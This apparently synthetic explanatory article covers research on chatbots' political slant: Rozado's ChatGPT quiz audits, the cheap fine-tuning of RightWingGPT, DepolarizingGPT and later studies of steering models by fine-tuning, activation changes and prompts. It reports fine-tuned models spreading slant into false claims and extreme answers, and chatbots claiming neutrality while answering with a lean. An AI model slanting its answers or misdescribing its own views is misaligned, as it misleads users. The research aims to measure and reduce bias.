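# RightWingGPT: David Rozado's experiment in cheaply setting a chatbot's political slant

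## How ChatGPT was tested for political leanings

RightWingGPT was a language model that gave right-leaning answers to political questions. David Rozado, a researcher at the New Zealand Institute of Skills and Technology, made it in early 2023 by further training one of OpenAI's models, at a computing cost of under $300, to show how cheaply anyone can set the political slant of such a system. In the announcement, which Marginal Revolution's *RightWingGPT* (2023) quotes, he called the name half a joke. But he chose the slant deliberately. He had just given OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, a series of political quizzes, and its answers had leaned left.

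### How a chatbot is built

ChatGPT and its rivals begin as large language models, programs that developers train on a very large body of text to predict the next token. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, on average a little shorter than an English word. This first stage of training produces a base model, which has learned a great deal about language and the world but makes a poor assistant because it only continues documents. Given a question, it may write an answer or add more questions, as if continuing an exam sheet.

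Later stages of training teach the base model to answer questions. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a small set of chosen examples, usually questions paired with good answers, and its own answers come to resemble them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate different answers to the same question, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers then train the chatbot to give answers that would rate highly. Methods vary between developers; Meta's Llama 3.1, as Tam explains in *The Neutral Mask* (2026), learned from preferences between answers without reinforcement learning.

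A political slant is a regular tilt towards one side on contested questions. It could enter at any of these stages without anyone intending it. The original text may contain more from one side than the other, and the people who write and rate the example answers have their own views.

### Fifteen quizzes in January 2023

Rozado tested ChatGPT with political orientation tests, questionnaires that use answers on political issues to place the respondent on a scale or match them with a party or ideology. Researchers testing chatbots have most often used the Political Compass Test. It has 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", each with four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers gives two coordinates between −10 and 10, one economic (left to right) and one social (libertarian to authoritarian).

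The test's makers keep the weights secret. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reconstructed them by submitting sets of answers and fitting a linear model to the resulting scores. Changing one economic answer from one extreme to the other shifts the economic coordinate by 1.11 points on average, while the same change to a social answer shifts the social coordinate by 0.47. Each economic answer counts for more because fewer propositions contribute to the economic score.

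For *Danger in the Machine* (2023), Rozado typed every question from 15 political orientation tests into the 9 January 2023 version of ChatGPT, entered its replies into the online tests and recorded the results. For the Pew Research Center's typology quiz, he used replies from the 15 December 2022 version because the January version refused some of the questions. Fourteen results were left-leaning. The Political Compass put ChatGPT in its left-libertarian quadrant, Pew's quiz classified it as an "establishment liberal", and the iSideWith quiz matched it with parties including the Democratic Party and the Green Party. The Nolan Test, which scores economic and personal issues separately, classified it as "moderate". Repeat runs gave similar results. Rozado put the questions and answers online as *Responses of ChatGPT to 15 political orientation tests* (2023).

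The labels reflected ChatGPT's answers, which opposed the death penalty and favoured abortion, legal marijuana, a minimum wage, more immigration and higher taxes on the wealthy. Rozado granted that a substantial part of the public holds many of these views. He also did not object to a chatbot taking a firm position on questions that evidence can settle, such as whether vaccines cause autism. He objected to its answers on questions of values, particularly because they did not match how ChatGPT described itself. When asked directly about its politics, the chatbot mostly replied that it had none and that it gave neutral, factual information. It only occasionally mentioned that its training text might contain bias.

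The fifteen tests overlap, so their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement among fifteen independent measurements would be. According to the reference list of Rozado's journal article on the audit, *The Political Biases of ChatGPT* (2023), six of the tests came from a single website, IDRlabs. One of those six was the Spanish version of a political-coordinates test that was also used in English.

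Other teams, however, reached the same result using different methods. Researchers in Munich and Hamburg concluded in January 2023 that ChatGPT had a "pro-environmental, left-libertarian orientation", according to Brookings' *The politics of AI*. In *More human than human* (2024), Motoki and two colleagues asked ChatGPT to answer as a supporter of one political side, then compared those answers with its ordinary ones. This method doesn't depend on a quiz-maker's view of where the political centre lies. ChatGPT's ordinary answers resembled those it gave as a supporter of the left.

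Rozado suspected three causes of ChatGPT's leftward tilt. Its training text probably came largely from news organisations, universities and social media platforms, whose staff lean left in most surveys. The people who rated its answers may have favoured their own political side, or followed instructions that favoured it. OpenAI's designers may also have built in a tilt, knowingly or not, through choices about the model and its filters. An audit of a finished chatbot cannot separate these causes, and Rozado did not claim that it could.

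### Twenty-four chatbots and a stubborn exception

Rozado automated and expanded the exercise in *The political preferences of LLMs* (2024). Between December 2023 and January 2024, he gave 24 chatbots 11 tests, ten times each, for a total of 2,640 runs. The chatbots included GPT-4, Gemini, Claude and Grok, as well as open models from the Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen families. Newer models have since replaced all of them, so the figures describe only past models.

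Rozado's script sent each question with an empty chat history so that one answer could not influence the next. It added an opening and a closing phrase, picked at random from lists of 18 and 28, to press the model to choose one of the listed answers. Another model, gpt-3.5-turbo, then matched the reply to an option. Rozado checked 119 of these matches by hand and agreed with 93 percent of them. If a reply fitted no option, the script sent the question again, up to ten times. These retries mattered for the more reluctant chatbots, such as GPT-4. About a third of its replies fitted no option, mostly because it answered that it had no political preferences.

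On the Political Compass, the 24 chatbots averaged −3.69 on the economic axis and −4.19 on the social axis, which placed them on the libertarian left. By the reconstructed weights, changing three or four economic answers from one extreme to the other shifts the economic score by about 3.69 points. The lean was therefore moderate, but notable for how widely chatbots from different companies and countries shared it. Nearly all the other tests gave similar results, although the Political Spectrum Quiz showed no significant lean on its authoritarian-to-libertarian axis.

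The Nolan Test was again the exception, placing most of the chatbots in the centre as it had placed ChatGPT a year earlier. Rozado had no explanation. Because the same quiz gave a different result from the others both times, the cause is probably the quiz itself. But this doesn't show which quiz puts the centre in the right place, since every quiz-maker has to decide what counts as the middle. Rozado later conceded in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) that such tests inevitably have calibration biases.

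The choice of measure can greatly affect the result. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 43 models with real people instead of scoring them on a quiz-maker's scale. When the models voted on 1,221 bills that had come before the US Congress, their positions on the main partisan dimension were spread across the gap between the two parties. But on 46 policy questions from a survey of 60,000 American voters, every model fell on the Democratic side, and some were well to the left of the average strong Democrat.

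### Base models, and what a score in the middle means

If the slant comes from the later stages of training, base models should not have it. Rozado gave the same tests to five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, and all five scored near the centre, but he did not treat this as conclusive. Of the base models' replies, 42 percent were invalid, against 11 percent for the chatbots. When the script found a valid answer in a base model's reply, Rozado's own reading of a sample agreed with it only 56 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is complete, was 0.41 for the base models and 0.91 for the chatbots. The base models' scores were also hardly distinguishable from those produced by random answers.

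There is a more general trouble with central scores. Take an invented quiz with four questions, each scored from −2 (firmly left) to +2 (firmly right):

| Question | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on the rich | Keep as they are (0) | Raise sharply (−2) |
| Immigration | Keep as it is (0) | Stop it (+2) |
| Abortion | Keep the present law (0) | Remove all limits (−2) |
| Police budgets | Keep as they are (0) | Double them (+2) |
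| Average | 0 | 0 |

Anna is a steady moderate, while Ben holds four strong opinions that cancel out. They get the same result on the quiz, as would someone who answered at random, who would also tend to score near zero. Rozado made this point too. He thought the base models resembled Ben, whereas DepolarizingGPT, a model he had fine-tuned to be moderate, resembled Anna.

Tam's comparison of two versions of Llama 3.1 8B supports his claim about base models. She gave both versions the openings of sentences to complete. The base version continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", but described abortion access as "a right, not a privilege". It wrote in whichever partisan voice the opening suggested. The tuned version produced neutral descriptions or lists of arguments on both sides.

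Finished chatbots can also mix liberal and conservative views. Among the models that Aldahoul and colleagues tested, Mistral Large gave liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative ones on policing. To measure how mixed the answers were, the researchers scored each liberal answer −1 and each conservative answer +1 and took the variance, which is 1 for an even split and 0 when all the answers lean the same way. The median American voter scored about 0.79. The average model scored 0.60, close to the figure for strong partisans, so its answers were less mixed than most voters' but still far from uniform.

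Later work has narrowed down where the slant arises but has not settled the question. Aldahoul and colleagues gave the voter survey to base and tuned versions of three models. The base versions mostly scored near the centre, and the tuned versions all scored further left, by 1.0 to 3.4 points on a scale where the average strong Democrat stood at about −3. This was a better test than Rozado's because they ran every version with the answer options in both orders and excluded a fourth model whose base version picked whichever option came first. The base versions they kept gave largely the same answers in either order, so random answering cannot explain their central scores. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) found a smaller gap between base and tuned models in how favourably they wrote about Joe Biden and Donald Trump. The base models already leaned towards Biden, and the tuned versions leaned further.

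The slant may originate earlier, in the training text. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the data behind three open models and used other language models to sort the documents by political leaning. Most documents were not political. Among the political ones, the data for the first stage of training held between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. For one model, OLMo 3, they could also examine the later stages, where the ratio rose to 6.28 in the fine-tuning examples and 4.46 in the preference data. The base version of OLMo 3 already leaned the same way as the tuned versions, but less strongly. Across eight policy issues, the positions in the data and the positions of the models correlated at 0.88 on average. Ceron and colleagues caution that this is a correlation, and that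 nobody has shown that changing the data would change the model in proportion.

These results suggest that base models often have a faint lean and that tuning strengthens it. However, Rozado noted in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* that incoherent answers pull any measurement towards the middle. A base model's lean will therefore look weaker than it is, and later training could seem to strengthen it even if that training is perfectly neutral. He also maintained throughout that none of this is evidence of deliberate slanting. Raters' cultural assumptions could produce the lean, and so could training new chatbots on ChatGPT's output, though he doubted that this practice was widespread enough to explain all 24 models.

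### The "spinning arrow" dispute

All the quiz results above depend on forced choice, a format that makes the chatbot choose from a list. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) argued that this format produces much of what it appears to measure. They found 12 earlier studies that used the Political Compass on language models. Ten of these pressed the models to pick an option, including Rozado's 2023 audit, which added "please choose one of the following" to its questions.

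Röttger and colleagues first gave ten models the 62 propositions with the usual four options, but did not tell them to choose one. The four OpenAI models gave only one usable answer out of a combined 248. The most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, still failed to choose about a quarter of the time. In a sample of 100 unusable answers, 63 percent gave arguments for both sides and only 6 percent were refusals. The test has no option for answers that are balanced or perhaps evasive. Röttger and colleagues argued that if a model takes a side only when pressed to choose, that side is poor grounds for a conclusion about the model.

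They then restored the pressure and put the same propositions to two models, using ten near-identical phrasings of the opening question. When they asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" the proposition, its position moved from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4). Mistral's moved by a similar distance. Both shifts exceeded the gap between Biden and Trump on the Political Compass's own chart for the 2020 election. On 23 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 agreed under one phrasing and disagreed under another. Both models still stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant throughout.

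In their last experiment, Röttger and colleagues replaced the list of options with a writing task, such as a blog post that takes a clear stance on the proposition. On roughly one proposition in three, a model that had mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format now mostly disagreed, and there were no changes from disagreement to agreement. About two thirds of the reversals that affected the economic scale went from left to right. The researchers concluded that tests of this kind are more like a spinning arrow than a reliable instrument, and they advised others to make claims only about the particular setting they had tested.

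Rozado replied in the 2024 study that unstable answers should produce results in no consistent direction, but his results leaned the same way across retakes, models and nearly all the tests. For each model on each test, he calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the ten scores divided by their mean. The median was 8.03 percent, despite the random phrases around every question.

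Both sets of numbers can be right. Röttger and colleagues used one phrasing for all 62 propositions, so any effect it had on the answers could build up over the whole test. Rozado's script drew a new phrasing for each question, so these effects would largely have averaged out, and his results would vary little even if single phrasings matter a great deal. Rozado has the stronger case on the direction of the slant, since neither side's multiple-choice results ever put these chatbots on the right. But Röttger and colleagues are more convincing about exact positions, and a claim that a model scores −3.2 rather than −1.5 means very little.

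Rozado conceded the objection to forced choice, calling it "more valid", and recommended that future studies look at long, open-ended answers. The agreement between his tests does not answer this objection, because all eleven share the format. Tam goes further, arguing that a quiz cannot distinguish a chatbot that favours liberal policies from one whose default picks happen to match the liberal answers to those particular questions when it cannot give a balanced response.

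Some researchers still use the Political Compass. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites the consistent direction of Rozado's results as a reason to keep it, while granting that test results describe positions on the test and not unconstrained political reasoning. Others have looked for better questions. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) replaces the usual quiz's few dozen expert-written statements with thousands of motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments. In *Only a Little to the Left* (2025), Faulborn, Sen and colleagues object that the Political Compass has almost no documentation of how its makers developed it, and that it includes a proposition about astrology. They added questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running academic study, and let most of the answers be free text.

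Their scoring also deals with a weakness of agree-or-disagree questions. For left-wing statements they take the share of answers that agree minus the share that disagree, do the same for right-wing statements, and compute

(right score − left score) / 2

which runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right). A model that agrees with everything scores 1 on both kinds of statement, and so 0 overall. With this measure GPT-3.5 looked less left-wing than the Political Compass had made it look. Tuned models in general still came out on the left, which is some support for Rozado from a method that avoids most of what his critics disliked.

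Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, fine-tuned models on politically rich text and on neutral text, and found that the two kinds of text did not shift the models' scores differently. A change in quiz score after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence of a new slant unless the change is large, goes in the intended direction and also appears in the model's ordinary answers. This applies to RightWingGPT, which Rozado also checked with quizzes.

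## RightWingGPT: training a model to answer from the right for under $300

Rozado first listed the opinions he wanted the model to give. In the February 2023 announcement that Marginal Revolution quotes, he named support for the traditional family, Christian morality, low taxes, small government and free markets, and opposition to legalising drugs. He also wanted answers that favoured military intervention abroad and a larger defence budget, sided with the home country, and accepted some loss of civil liberties in return for protection from crime and terrorism.

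He picked this combination to be roughly the mirror image of ChatGPT. He pictured folding a chart like the Political Compass, with the authoritarian end at the top, along the diagonal from upper left to lower right, so that the two models would land on about the same spot. This fold sends a point (x, y) to (−y, −x), so a chatbot with hypothetical scores of (−3, −4) would have its counterpart at (4, 3), on the authoritarian right. "Right-wing" here therefore means the reverse of ChatGPT, which need not match what most conservative voters think. A right-leaning libertarian, for example, would agree with the tax policy but reject much of the rest.

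### The training examples

*The Crazy Years*, an online discussion thread, quotes the February announcement's figures of 354 right-leaning answers to questions from 11 political orientation tests and 489 longer answers to open-ended questions and comments. Rozado compiled these by hand, taking some from opinions common among Republican voters and some from conservative thinkers, including the economists Milton Friedman and Thomas Sowell and the philosopher Roger Scruton.

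He then had text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that could already follow instructions, reword the 843 items into 5,282 question-and-answer pairs, or about six versions of each. Researchers call such machine-made examples synthetic data. The rewording added no new opinions, but it put each one in several forms so that the model he was training would learn the opinion rather than a particular sentence.

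A month later, in *Danger in the Machine*, Rozado reported the same 354 quiz answers but only 224 long ones, and mentioned rewording only the questions. If the enlarged set still held 5,282 pairs, each of these 578 items had about nine versions. The February count may be higher because it includes replies to comments as well as to questions, or he may have trimmed the set between versions of the model. Both totals are under a thousand, so either one supports his argument that the job takes little data.

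### What the $300 paid for

Rozado sent the pairs to OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which used them to train a copy of a model called Davinci. The training slightly changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the wanted answer more probable after each prompt. Davinci's original training text had already covered English and what conservatives tend to think about taxes, so the examples only had to make it usually answer from one of the many viewpoints in that text. Rozado says so few examples were enough because of this reuse of earlier training, which is called transfer learning.

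Computing for the trials, training and testing cost less than $300 in total, or under 6 cents for each of the 5,282 pairs. The final training run alone must have cost less.

The $300 figure leaves out most of what a right-wing chatbot would cost. It excludes Rozado's own labour, which would come to about 70 hours at a guess of five minutes for each of 843 answers. It also excludes hosting. Rozado could not afford to keep the model running for the public, so he offered access to researchers instead. The largest omission is the cost of building Davinci, which OpenAI had already paid. The $300 covers only turning an existing model in a chosen direction. That is still a strikingly low price, but anyone doing the same would also need time to write the examples and a company willing to run the training.

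### Testing the result

Rozado gave the finished model political orientation tests that he had not used in training, and it consistently favoured right-of-centre answers. On the Political Compass, RightWingGPT and ChatGPT came out on opposite sides of the chart. He also demonstrated the model privately to some people, who all agreed that its answers to political questions leaned right.

Using fresh tests rules out the possibility that the model had simply memorised the answers. But political quizzes cover the same issues, so a model that has learned right-leaning answers on taxes, abortion and the death penalty from eleven of them will be asked about those issues again in the twelfth, in slightly different words. The scores therefore show that the model still gives right-leaning answers when the wording changes, but they are little evidence of how it answers on subjects that quizzes leave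 out.

The long answers are better evidence, although Rozado chose the people who judged them and reported no blind comparison with another model. Together, the results do fairly well by the standard that later work by Kamal and colleagues suggests for quiz scores after fine-tuning. The change was large, went in the intended direction, and also appeared in ordinary conversation.

### Davinci had no clear slant to overturn

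Rozado started from Davinci, not ChatGPT, so he did not turn a left-leaning chatbot into a right-leaning one for $300, as a chart showing both ChatGPT and RightWingGPT might suggest. Davinci was very probably a base model. Rozado placed it in OpenAI's GPT-3 family in his February announcement and in the GPT-3.5 family in his March brief, adding both times that it shared a recent ancestor with ChatGPT. The February description is more likely correct, because OpenAI at that time let customers fine-tune only its original GPT-3 models, which had not been trained to follow instructions.

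Rozado later tested base models and found that they scored near the centre, but he called the result inconclusive because their answers were so often incoherent. If Davinci was like them, the run gave a slant to a model that had no clear one. That is easier than reversing ChatGPT's slant, because there were no refusals to get past and no earlier round of human ratings pulling the other way. Rozado's later RightWingGPT, built on the chatbot model gpt-3.5-turbo, is a fairer test, and other researchers have since run several more tests.

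### Starting from a finished chatbot

In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) made a liberal and a conservative version of each of two finished chatbots, GPT-3.5 and the small Llama 3.2 1B. Each training example covered one item from a 12-item psychological scale of social and economic conservatism and had an answer of a sentence or two. They used far less data than Rozado, and a few dozen examples were enough. The liberal Llama needed 16 and the conservative one 33.

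They then put 105 political statements to every model, 105 times each, and let it reply freely. Another model sorted the replies into four degrees of agreement or a fifth category for replies that took no side. The share in that fifth category fell steeply:

| Model | Original | Liberal version | Conservative version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 92.55% | 0.42% | 1.66% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.02% | 3.54% | 12.56% |

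Among the replies that took a position, those from the liberal and conservative versions fell on opposite sides of the originals'. The team spent under $10 on OpenAI's service. Their test has the same weakness as Rozado's, since the training examples and many of the test statements come from the same account of conservatism. But their experiment, unlike his, started with a chatbot that nearly always declined to take sides, and a few dozen examples both ended that habit and determined which side it took.

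A prompt may be enough to overcome a chatbot's reluctance to take political sides, without any training. Rozado reported in UnHerd in March 2023 that the new GPT-4 mostly refused to take sides on political questions until he told it to take a stand and answer in one word. Its answers then leaned left, much as ChatGPT's had. But this kind of prompt brings out a lean the model already has, while fine-tuning can give it the opposite one.

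### Doing it without OpenAI

A company that runs a fine-tuning service can refuse a customer, but anyone can download an open model's weights and fine-tune it themselves. In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) trained two open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, on a single Nvidia A40 graphics processor. They took posts from Truth Social for the right and from Democratic-leaning Reddit forums for the left, rather than writing examples by hand. They then used a larger model, Llama 3 70B, to discard posts that did not express the intended politics and to write an instruction that each remaining post could answer. This produced 9,000 right-leaning examples and 11,000 left-leaning ones.

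Social media posts are uneven training material, so Agiza and colleagues also had the larger model write two polished answers to the same instruction, one from the side they wanted the model to take and one from the other. They made 2,800 pairs for the right and 2,300 for the left. They then trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, a method that makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. To save computing, they kept the original weights fixed and trained a small set of added ones.

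GPT-4 scored the results from 0 (strongly left) to 20 (strongly right), and the right-trained Llama moved close to 20. Political Compass scores also moved in the intended directions. Training on the raw posts without instructions worked poorly, which suggests that the question-and-answer format accounts for much of the effect. GPT-4's scores rest on five prompts, two of them identical, so the evidence is weaker than the number of examples implies. Individual answers also didn't always match the intended slant. The left-trained Mistral, for example, described itself as libertarian when asked about its ideology. The contrast was clearer on public education, which Brown University's *Researchers show how AI tools can be tuned* (2024) lists among the test questions. The left-trained version called public education a fundamental right, and the right-trained one called it "a joke".

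In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) shifted a model's political slant without any training. They changed its activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes a text. They averaged the activations for examples of one political position, did the same for the opposing position, and subtracted one average from the other. Shifting the activations in the direction of this difference while the model wrote an answer moved its Political Compass results towards the chosen side in English, Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. The method leaves the weights unchanged, so whoever runs the model can switch the slant on and off, but it requires access to the model's internals. The results also share the weaknesses of the Political Compass, though the team used eleven phrasings to guard against the effect of any single one.

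All of these experiments set out to produce a slant by showing the model partisan answers or positions, but the newest result came from training on encyclopaedia articles. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) describes further training of Qwen3-8B, an open Chinese model, on political content from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopaedia of Elon Musk's company xAI. The study measured how often the model came round to the position of the user it was debating. After training on Wikipedia, it did so 13.1 percentage points more often for left-wing users than for right-wing ones. After training on Grokipedia, it did so 1.2 points more often for right-wing users, a shift of 14.4 points before rounding. For the larger Qwen3-32B, the gap shrank from 8.6 points with Wikipedia to 0.1 with Grokipedia.

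This appears to conflict with two other findings. Raw posts had little effect in *PoliTune*, and Kamal and colleagues found that political text changed quiz scores no differently from neutral text. The discrepancy may come from what was measured. Those studies measured a model's quiz answers, while this one measured whom the model gives way to in an argument, which a quiz would not detect.

### Wrong answers about facts

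RightWingGPT's answers went beyond the opinions on Rozado's list. In private trials in 2023, WIRED got the answer that Donald Trump had won the 2020 presidential election, which Joe Biden won. The New York Times got misinformation when it asked about conspiracy theories.

These are plain failures by Rozado's own distinction between questions of fact and questions of value. His target list consisted of values and policies, none of which required false answers.

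The election answer may reflect the age of the training text rather than the slant. OpenAI gave October 2019 as the end of the original Davinci's training text, so if the question did not name a year, the latest presidential election in that text was the one Trump won in 2016. The cutoff would not explain the conspiracy theories, but base models pick up many falsehoods from the internet. Rozado would have needed to put the same questions to the unmodified Davinci to tell which errors came with the slant and which were there before.

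Some probably do come with the slant. One right-leaning training pair in *PoliTune* is about how to make sure sources are credible. The preferred answer relies on conservative think tanks, Fox News and Breitbart, while the rejected answer compares several news outlets, academic journals and fact-checking sites. A model trained on that pair learns to avoid the more careful way of checking a fact as well as to favor a political side.

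Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tested this kind of spillover directly, using examples that contained nothing false or extreme. They trained GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with right-leaning answers in dry academic prose, and made matching versions with left-leaning and balanced answers. They then asked about subjects the examples didn't cover, such as criminal justice, the environment and medicine. Another model scored each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left). Across ten subjects, the average score fell by 0.19 after right-leaning training and rose by 0.17 after left-leaning training. In a separate test of 159 forced choices, which needed no model as judge, the right-trained version picked the left-leaning option 23 percent of the time and the left-trained version picked it 84 percent of the time.

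Some answers went much further than the training examples. The right-trained model gave extreme replies in 28 percent of samples when asked eight open questions about what it thought of a social group, while the original model gave none. A version trained on the same content in a chattier tone attributed most of the gap between Black and white IQ scores to genetics. The left-trained model argued that redistributing power usually takes violence or the threat of it, though the prompt had asked for the best case for revolution.

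Graham and colleagues suggest that the model infers what sort of person would have written the examples, then answers everything else as that person might. This would help explain RightWingGPT's conspiracy theories, because Rozado's examples were openly partisan and covered far more topics than economics, and many writers on the internet combine such opinions with false beliefs about elections. A 2026 experiment on a different model cannot settle what went wrong in 2023, but it makes the slant a more likely cause than the trials alone could.

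A comparison with prompting supports this account. When the researchers put five of the right-leaning examples into the prompt of the unmodified GPT-4.1, its answers on economics shifted right almost as much as they had with training (−0.22 compared with −0.23). On criminal justice, the prompt shifted answers slightly left (+0.11), while training shifted them right (−0.31). Prompting can therefore produce right-leaning answers on one subject at almost no cost. Much of what training adds is the spread to other subjects, which the person paying for it may not want.

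The spread also happens by accident. Training on 62 practical questions about business and finance, with answers that leaned one way only incidentally, produced about three quarters of the effect. The size of the effect depends on the model and the measure. Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, moved by only −0.04 after training on the right-leaning economics examples, and on a set of questions from Pew's surveys, the right-trained GPT-4.1 shifted only from 0.05 to 0.01. Mixing in an equal number of ordinary assistant examples weakened the effect unevenly. The right-trained model kept a significant shift in two of the ten subjects, while the left-trained model kept one in all ten.

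## DepolarizingGPT: three models and three answers

Rozado built the first RightWingGPT to warn about slanted chatbots, and its successor became part of a project to reduce political polarisation. Steve McIntosh, a political philosopher who co-founded a think tank called the Institute for Cultural Evolution in 2013, read about the experiment and suggested that he and Rozado build a chatbot for this purpose. They made DepolarizingGPT, a free website that gives three answers to every question: one from the left, one from the right and one they call "depolarizing" or "integrating". Rozado and McIntosh argue in *How artificial intelligence can be used to reduce polarization* that all chatbots have some bias, so it is better to put the biases side by side than to deny them. They hoped that people who read all three answers would be less inclined to vilify the other side.

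The pair planned to launch in July 2023, according to Fox News. McIntosh (2023) announced the finished site that December, and their op-ed about it appeared in The Fulcrum the same month. McIntosh later reported in *Announcing an Update to DepolarizingGPT The 3-Answer Political AI Chatbot* that the integrating answer now came from GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model. He mentioned no change to the left and right answers.

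It is unclear whether the site still runs. In *Rethinking Political Talk*, the blogger David Gurteen (2025) described it as available in May 2025, and the Institute for Cultural Evolution's *Programs and Partnerships* page lists it among the think tank's projects. But unless Rozado has replaced them, the two partisan models are customised copies of a model from 2023 and work only as long as OpenAI hosts them.

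### How Rozado trained the three models

That model was gpt-3.5-turbo, from the family that powered ChatGPT. Rozado used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make three versions of it, training each with two passes over its text. The sizes below come from his 2024 study, and the averages are calculated from them.

| Model | Main sources | Snippets | Tokens | Average tokens per snippet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
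| LeftWingGPT | The Atlantic, The New Yorker, The New Republic; writers such as Bill McKibben and Joseph Stiglitz | 34,434 | 7.6 million | 221 |
| RightWingGPT | National Review, The American Conservative, City Journal; writers such as Roger Scruton and Thomas Sowell | 31,848 | 6.8 million | 214 |
| DepolarizingGPT | The Institute for Cultural Evolution; McIntosh's book *Developmental Politics* | 14,293 | 17.1 million | 1,196 |

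All three training sets also contained synthetic data, which Rozado made by having gpt-3.5-turbo answer political questions from the left, from the right or in line with the think tank's principles. He then trained the same model on those answers. The model could therefore already write a right-leaning answer when asked, and the training made it do so by default.

The two partisan sets are similar in size, but the third has fewer than half as many snippets as either of them and more than twice as many tokens. Its average snippet is about as long as a newspaper column, compared with a long paragraph in the other two. If the integrating answers read as more thoughtful or more long-winded than the others, the reason could be the length of the training texts rather than their philosophy.

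The third set may also be mostly synthetic. Rozado's paper does not break down its 17.1 million tokens, but a 100,000-word book would supply less than 1 percent of them, and a small think tank is unlikely to have published the other 12 million words or so. Unless Rozado reused the same passages many times, gpt-3.5-turbo probably generated much of the text.

The reported cost of about $2,000 comes from *How Chatbots became Political* (Mowshowitz, 2024), an essay for The New York Times, and covers only LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT. The final training runs should have cost less. OpenAI charged $0.008 per thousand training tokens when it opened gpt-3.5-turbo to fine-tuning in August 2023, so two passes over the 14.4 million tokens in the partisan sets would have cost about $230. The rest may have paid for trial runs, synthetic data and testing, but a small campaign group could afford even the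 full $2,000.

### Moving a model that already leaned left

Rozado gave the new models the 11 political orientation tests he had used on 24 existing chatbots. On the four tests that plot results on two axes, RightWingGPT scored on the right, LeftWingGPT on the left and DepolarizingGPT nearer the centre. The other seven gave similar results. The first RightWingGPT had learned from hundreds of quiz answers, but Rozado does not list any among the new models' training sources. The new scores are therefore somewhat better evidence that a slant learned from ordinary political writing also affects quiz answers, although the synthetic answers probably covered many of the same issues as the tests.

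The more important difference is that Rozado started with gpt-3.5-turbo, which, unlike Davinci, was already a chat model with a leftward lean. A second round of examples was enough to make it lean right. Rozado used about six times as many examples as in the first experiment but did not test whether he needed them. Wachter and colleagues later made GPT-3.5 conservative with a few dozen examples.

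LeftWingGPT shows that the method also works with left-wing material. It is weaker evidence than RightWingGPT of how far training can move a model, because gpt-3.5-turbo already leaned left.

### The "integrating" answer

McIntosh's philosophy divides American politics into traditional, modernist and progressive worldviews. He thinks each has values worth keeping, and that good policy combines them in what he calls a "win-win-win". Rozado and McIntosh say that the third answer tries to "transcend centrism" and does not simply take a midpoint between left and right. They admit that some answers fall short of this.

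McIntosh's update suggests questions to try, including whether Congress should have term limits, but gives no sample answers. An invented example can illustrate the difference he has in mind. A centrist might propose a compromise, such as a generous limit of 18 years. An integrating answer would start from what each camp values, perhaps fresh faces for one and experience for the other. It might then propose limiting how long members can chair a committee, so that experienced members stay but power changes hands.

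The quiz scores cannot show whether the chatbot achieves this. The quizzes' fixed options leave no room for a new proposal, and the steady moderation that Rozado saw in DepolarizingGPT's scores is hard to tell apart from the centrism that the op-ed proposes to go beyond. The scores also describe the original model, so they cannot be used to judge the integrating answers that GPT-4o now writes.

Another problem is that the integrating answer has its own politics. The left and right answers draw on many writers who disagree with one another, while the third draws on a single think tank with a theory of how American culture should develop. Someone who believes one side is simply right about abortion would probably see an "integrating" answer as another opponent's view. The label "depolarizing" makes the third answer's politics harder to notice because it presents that answer as the solution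 to the other two.

Choosing the partisan sources also required judgement. Rozado told Fox News that "we avoided sources with deranged viewpoints", and McIntosh spoke of showing people a "responsible" right and a "responsible" left. The sources were mostly established magazines and well-known intellectuals, so a populist Republican or a socialist might not recognise either answer as theirs.

### Other ideas of neutrality

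Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no design could avoid this kind of judgement. They reason that neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, and that declining to take a position tends to help the side that is already stronger. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a policy brief on the same work, adds that moderate opinions are political positions too, which is the point most relevant to DepolarizingGPT.

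Fisher and colleagues still think that a chatbot can be more or less neutral. They describe eight ways to approximate neutrality, each with a cost:

| Technique | What happens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The chatbot declines to answer | Users may miss information they need |
| Avoidance | It gives related facts but no direct answer | The reply can confuse, or seem to endorse the facts it mentions |
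| Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable views | Someone must decide what is reasonable, and weak views may look as credible as strong ones |
| Output transparency | It gives a slanted answer and labels the slant | The answer can still do harm |
| Uniform neutrality | It treats all users and comparable topics alike | It cannot adapt to the user |
| Reflective neutrality | It mirrors each user's politics | It may entrench what the user already thinks |
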